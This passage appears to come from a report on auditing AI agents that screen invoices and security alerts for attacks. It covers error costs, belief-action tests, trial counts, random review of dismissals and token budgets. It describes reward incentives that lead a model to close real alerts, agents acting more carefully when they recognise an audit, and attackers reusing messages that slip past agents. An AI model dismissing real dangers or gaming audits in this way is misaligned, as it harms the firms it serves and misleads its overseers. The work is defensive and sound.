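Suppose one invoice agent had GPT-5's error rates and another had Claude's. A missed hijack costs $9,700 more than holding the invoice would have, and a needless hold costs $300. In a test of 100 invoices, half of them fraudulent, GPT-5's errors would cost $19,400 and Claude's $1,200. But in 1,000 real invoices with 20 hijacks, GPT-5's errors would cost about $7,800 and Claude's about $23,500, because there are many more genuine invoices to hold by mistake. A designer needs separate rates for missed hijacks and needless holds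 to calculate this. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) likewise has separate tests for thinking too much and too little.

To measure wasted effort, the designer can run each harmless case with and without the strange message and compare the tokens used. Needless holds and reports also count as wasted effort, since they use up money and people's attention.

An agent that deliberates less doesn't necessarily miss more attacks. In the experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, the simplest agent used about 5,000 tokens per alert and missed the fewest attacks. Another agent, which wrote and answered questions to check its conclusions, used about 33,000 tokens per alert. Its checking corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones.

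The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. With the same underlying model as the simpler agents, this system missed 3.1% of attacks. It sent 18.4% of alerts to people, while the simpler agents sent 8.5–14.0%. Because 18.0% of all alerts were attacks and the system missed few of them, few of the alerts it sent to people were false alarms.

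Separate scores can also reveal a blind spot that training has created. Canale trained a small model with rewards of 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending a false alarm to a person, −1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for sending a real attack to a person. If p is the chance that an alert is real, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it on, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. In all six training runs, the model became more likely to close alerts for unfamiliar types of attack, wrongly closing 43–86% of them, up from 36%. Canale suspects that the model learned this incentive but could not confirm it.

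The invoice agent should pay only if the chance of fraud is below 3%. Making that the break-even point would require raising the penalty for closing a real alarm from 1 to about 32. Even that might not work, since a fivefold penalty gave mixed results in Canale's tests. This was partly because the training method scores each answer relative to others in the same group. The designer should therefore measure how often the trained agent dismisses real dangers.

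### Checking that behaviour follows belief

An agent may pass matched cases because it has learned what a good answer looks like. To find out whether the agent's caution will carry over to new situations, the designer needs to know how its actions depend on its beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers inferred a single number z for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. This worked well for the most capable models. They described each decision with the formula

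log odds of acting = a + b × log odds of z

The model's actual decision threshold is the point where it is as likely to act as not, which occurs when the log odds of z equal −a/b. If the invoice agent has a = 7 and b = 2, it starts holding invoices when its belief in fraud reaches about 3%, as it should. If exotic wording lowers a to 3, the threshold rises to about 18%. The agent would pay many invoices that it believes are too risky, and the designer would know that the wording had changed its decision rule and not only its belief.

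Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold, the costs of two errors, and a bet. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the description, while the strongest model's stayed close to the one the instructions implied. In a separate test of two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated for the same case came from differences in their preceding reasoning. An audit should therefore run each case several times and measure the model's belief and action after the same reasoning.

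The method can't test the very low probabilities that make speculative hypotheses difficult. The lowest threshold tested was 5%, and the fitting procedure treated any stated probability below one in 10,000 as one in 10,000. A model that follows a 5% threshold may still behave erratically at one in a billion.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the St. Petersburg game, which offers tiny chances of huge prizes. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but people usually offer only a small sum to play.

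Most models seemed equally cautious. Of 28 models, 26 made finite bids, and the median bid across all 28 was $10. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 flips, 26 models bid its expected value of $21. At least 12 models must therefore have bid more for the limited game, even though it never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. So their low bids in the original game didn't come from a consistent way of handling small chances. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for most of the models and asked only for a number, so agents that deliberate may do better.

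Telling a model to imagine being human left its pattern of responses unchanged in 73 of 112 comparisons, which suggests that an instruction to be sensible won't fix the problem. The invoice agent's designer can vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Raising the threatened loss from a trillion dollars to a quadrillion shouldn't change what the agent does about an unsupported claim, but changing the account number should.

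A more direct test is to change the agent's beliefs, as in the experiments on o3 described earlier. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) train opposite beliefs into two copies of a model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a model may distrust its prompt.

A designer could train one copy of the invoice agent on documents in which strange warnings usually prove true, and another on documents in which they usually prove false, then give both the same matched cases. When the records settle the matter, the copies should act alike. If one holds 70% of invoices with matching account numbers and the other holds 20%, the agent is relying on what it learned about strange warnings in training and giving too little weight to the records.

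Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose motives they already knew. They trained three copies of a model, one to please the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right motive each time. The designer of an invoice agent can test an audit the same way, by training a copy of the agent to ignore any warning that mentions a simulation. If the audit misses this planted blind spot, it will probably miss unknown ones too.

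This approach requires access to the model's training, and the extra training may change other behaviour. An agent that recognises the audit may also act more carefully than usual, which is one of the risks of metagaming. The designer should therefore make test cases hard to tell from real invoices.

### How many trials are enough

If an agent misses a fraction r of real alarms, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, which gives the rule of three used earlier. Catching 3,000 real alarms without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A few misses would raise that bound considerably.

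| Misses in 3,000 real alarms | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 |

Only cases with a real danger count towards the 3,000. At a fraud rate of 2%, 3,000 ordinary invoices contain about 60 hijacks, and catching all 60 would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 5%. Published tests often include even fewer dangerous cases. In a second test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly (97.1%), but only five were attacks and it missed one of them. That result is compatible with a miss rate from below 1% to about 70%.

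The cases also have to be independent. If the designer produces 3,000 cases by rewording 30 families, and the agent tends to pass or fail a whole family at once, the test is closer to 30 trials than 3,000. A perfect score would then support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

Even a large, varied test supports conclusions only about cases like those in the test. Canale limited in advance which alerts Gemini 4 could close and sent the riskiest ones straight to people. In the first three simulations, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it missed none. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23. A perfect score on 25 attacks supports a miss rate below about 11%, but the rate in the new simulations was 17%. The difference could be chance, but the perfect score did not show that the system was safe.

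OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case outside a simulation. While staff were using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

Attackers make this problem worse because they don't choose messages at random. If one message in 10,000 gets past the agent, a test with 3,000 random messages has only a 26% chance of including one that does. An attacker who finds such a message can keep using it. Testing also can't show that an agent is safe enough to handle a trillion-dollar danger alone, because supporting a miss rate below one in a billion would take about three billion real alarms.

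### Reviewing a random sample

Since no test covers everything, people should keep checking what the agent dismisses in real use. If an attacker has exploited k dismissals and people review a random share s of all dismissals, the chance that they review at least one exploited dismissal is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Share reviewed | 1 exploited dismissal | 20 exploited dismissals | 60 exploited dismissals |
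|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

If a company's agent dismisses 1,000 claims a month, a 5% review means reading only 50 of them. Reviewers are more likely to catch a repeated trick than one used once, but an attacker who keeps using the same trick will still succeed 20 times on average by the time a reviewer sees a case. At $10,000 each, the company will have lost $200,000. A 20% review would reduce the average loss to $50,000.

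These figures assume that reviewers recognise every exploited dismissal they see. If they recognise only half, reviewing 5% of dismissals has a 40% chance of catching at least one of 20 exploited ones. Reviewers should therefore see the original message and the search results, because the agent's summary may repeat the mistake that led to the dismissal.

Software outside the agent should pick the sample, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can predict which cases people will read. It should also pick a larger share of the riskier dismissals. Given what Tsegai and colleagues found, the company might review every dismissal that followed an empty search and 5% of the rest.

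### Limiting the damage

The review depends on the agent logging what it dismisses. If each entry also names the sender, reviewers can find patterns that they couldn't see in any single decision. If 40 dismissed messages in a month mention the same supplier, a person should look at that supplier even if each message seemed silly. Software should group the entries by what would confirm them, for the same reason that the agent should group dangers before dismissing them.

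When the agent wrongly dismisses a case, a person can still catch the mistake if the case also reaches them another way. In Canale's first three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but it missed no attack completely because each attack had also set off another alert that stayed open. For invoices, the payment software could flag every changed account number to a person, whatever the agent concludes about the accompanying message.

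The limit on deliberation should loosen when independent evidence arrives. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a particular fraud at 0.1% and then gets a warning that is ten times more likely if the fraud is real. The chance rises to about 1%, still below the 3% at which the agent should hold the invoice. A second, independent warning of the same strength raises it to about 9%, so the agent should hold the invoice and may use more of its budget to investigate. But if both warnings come from the same sender, the second adds almost nothing. An agent that counted it in full would let anyone loosen the limit by sending the same email twice. Evidence should loosen the limit only if the sender could not have produced it, such as a change recorded in the company's own system.

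Finally, the designer should split the total limit for each decision into separate budgets for different sources. Suppose the agent has 5,000 tokens for an invoice and needs 300 to compare account numbers. With one shared budget, a message that sets off 4,900 tokens of reasoning leaves too few for the comparison. If the software reserves 1,000 tokens for the company's own records, no message can use up the tokens needed for the comparison. All unknown senders should share a single budget, since an attacker can create a thousand email addresses almost for free. If that budget runs out, the agent logs the unknown senders' remaining claims as unread, compares the account numbers and pays the invoice if they match.
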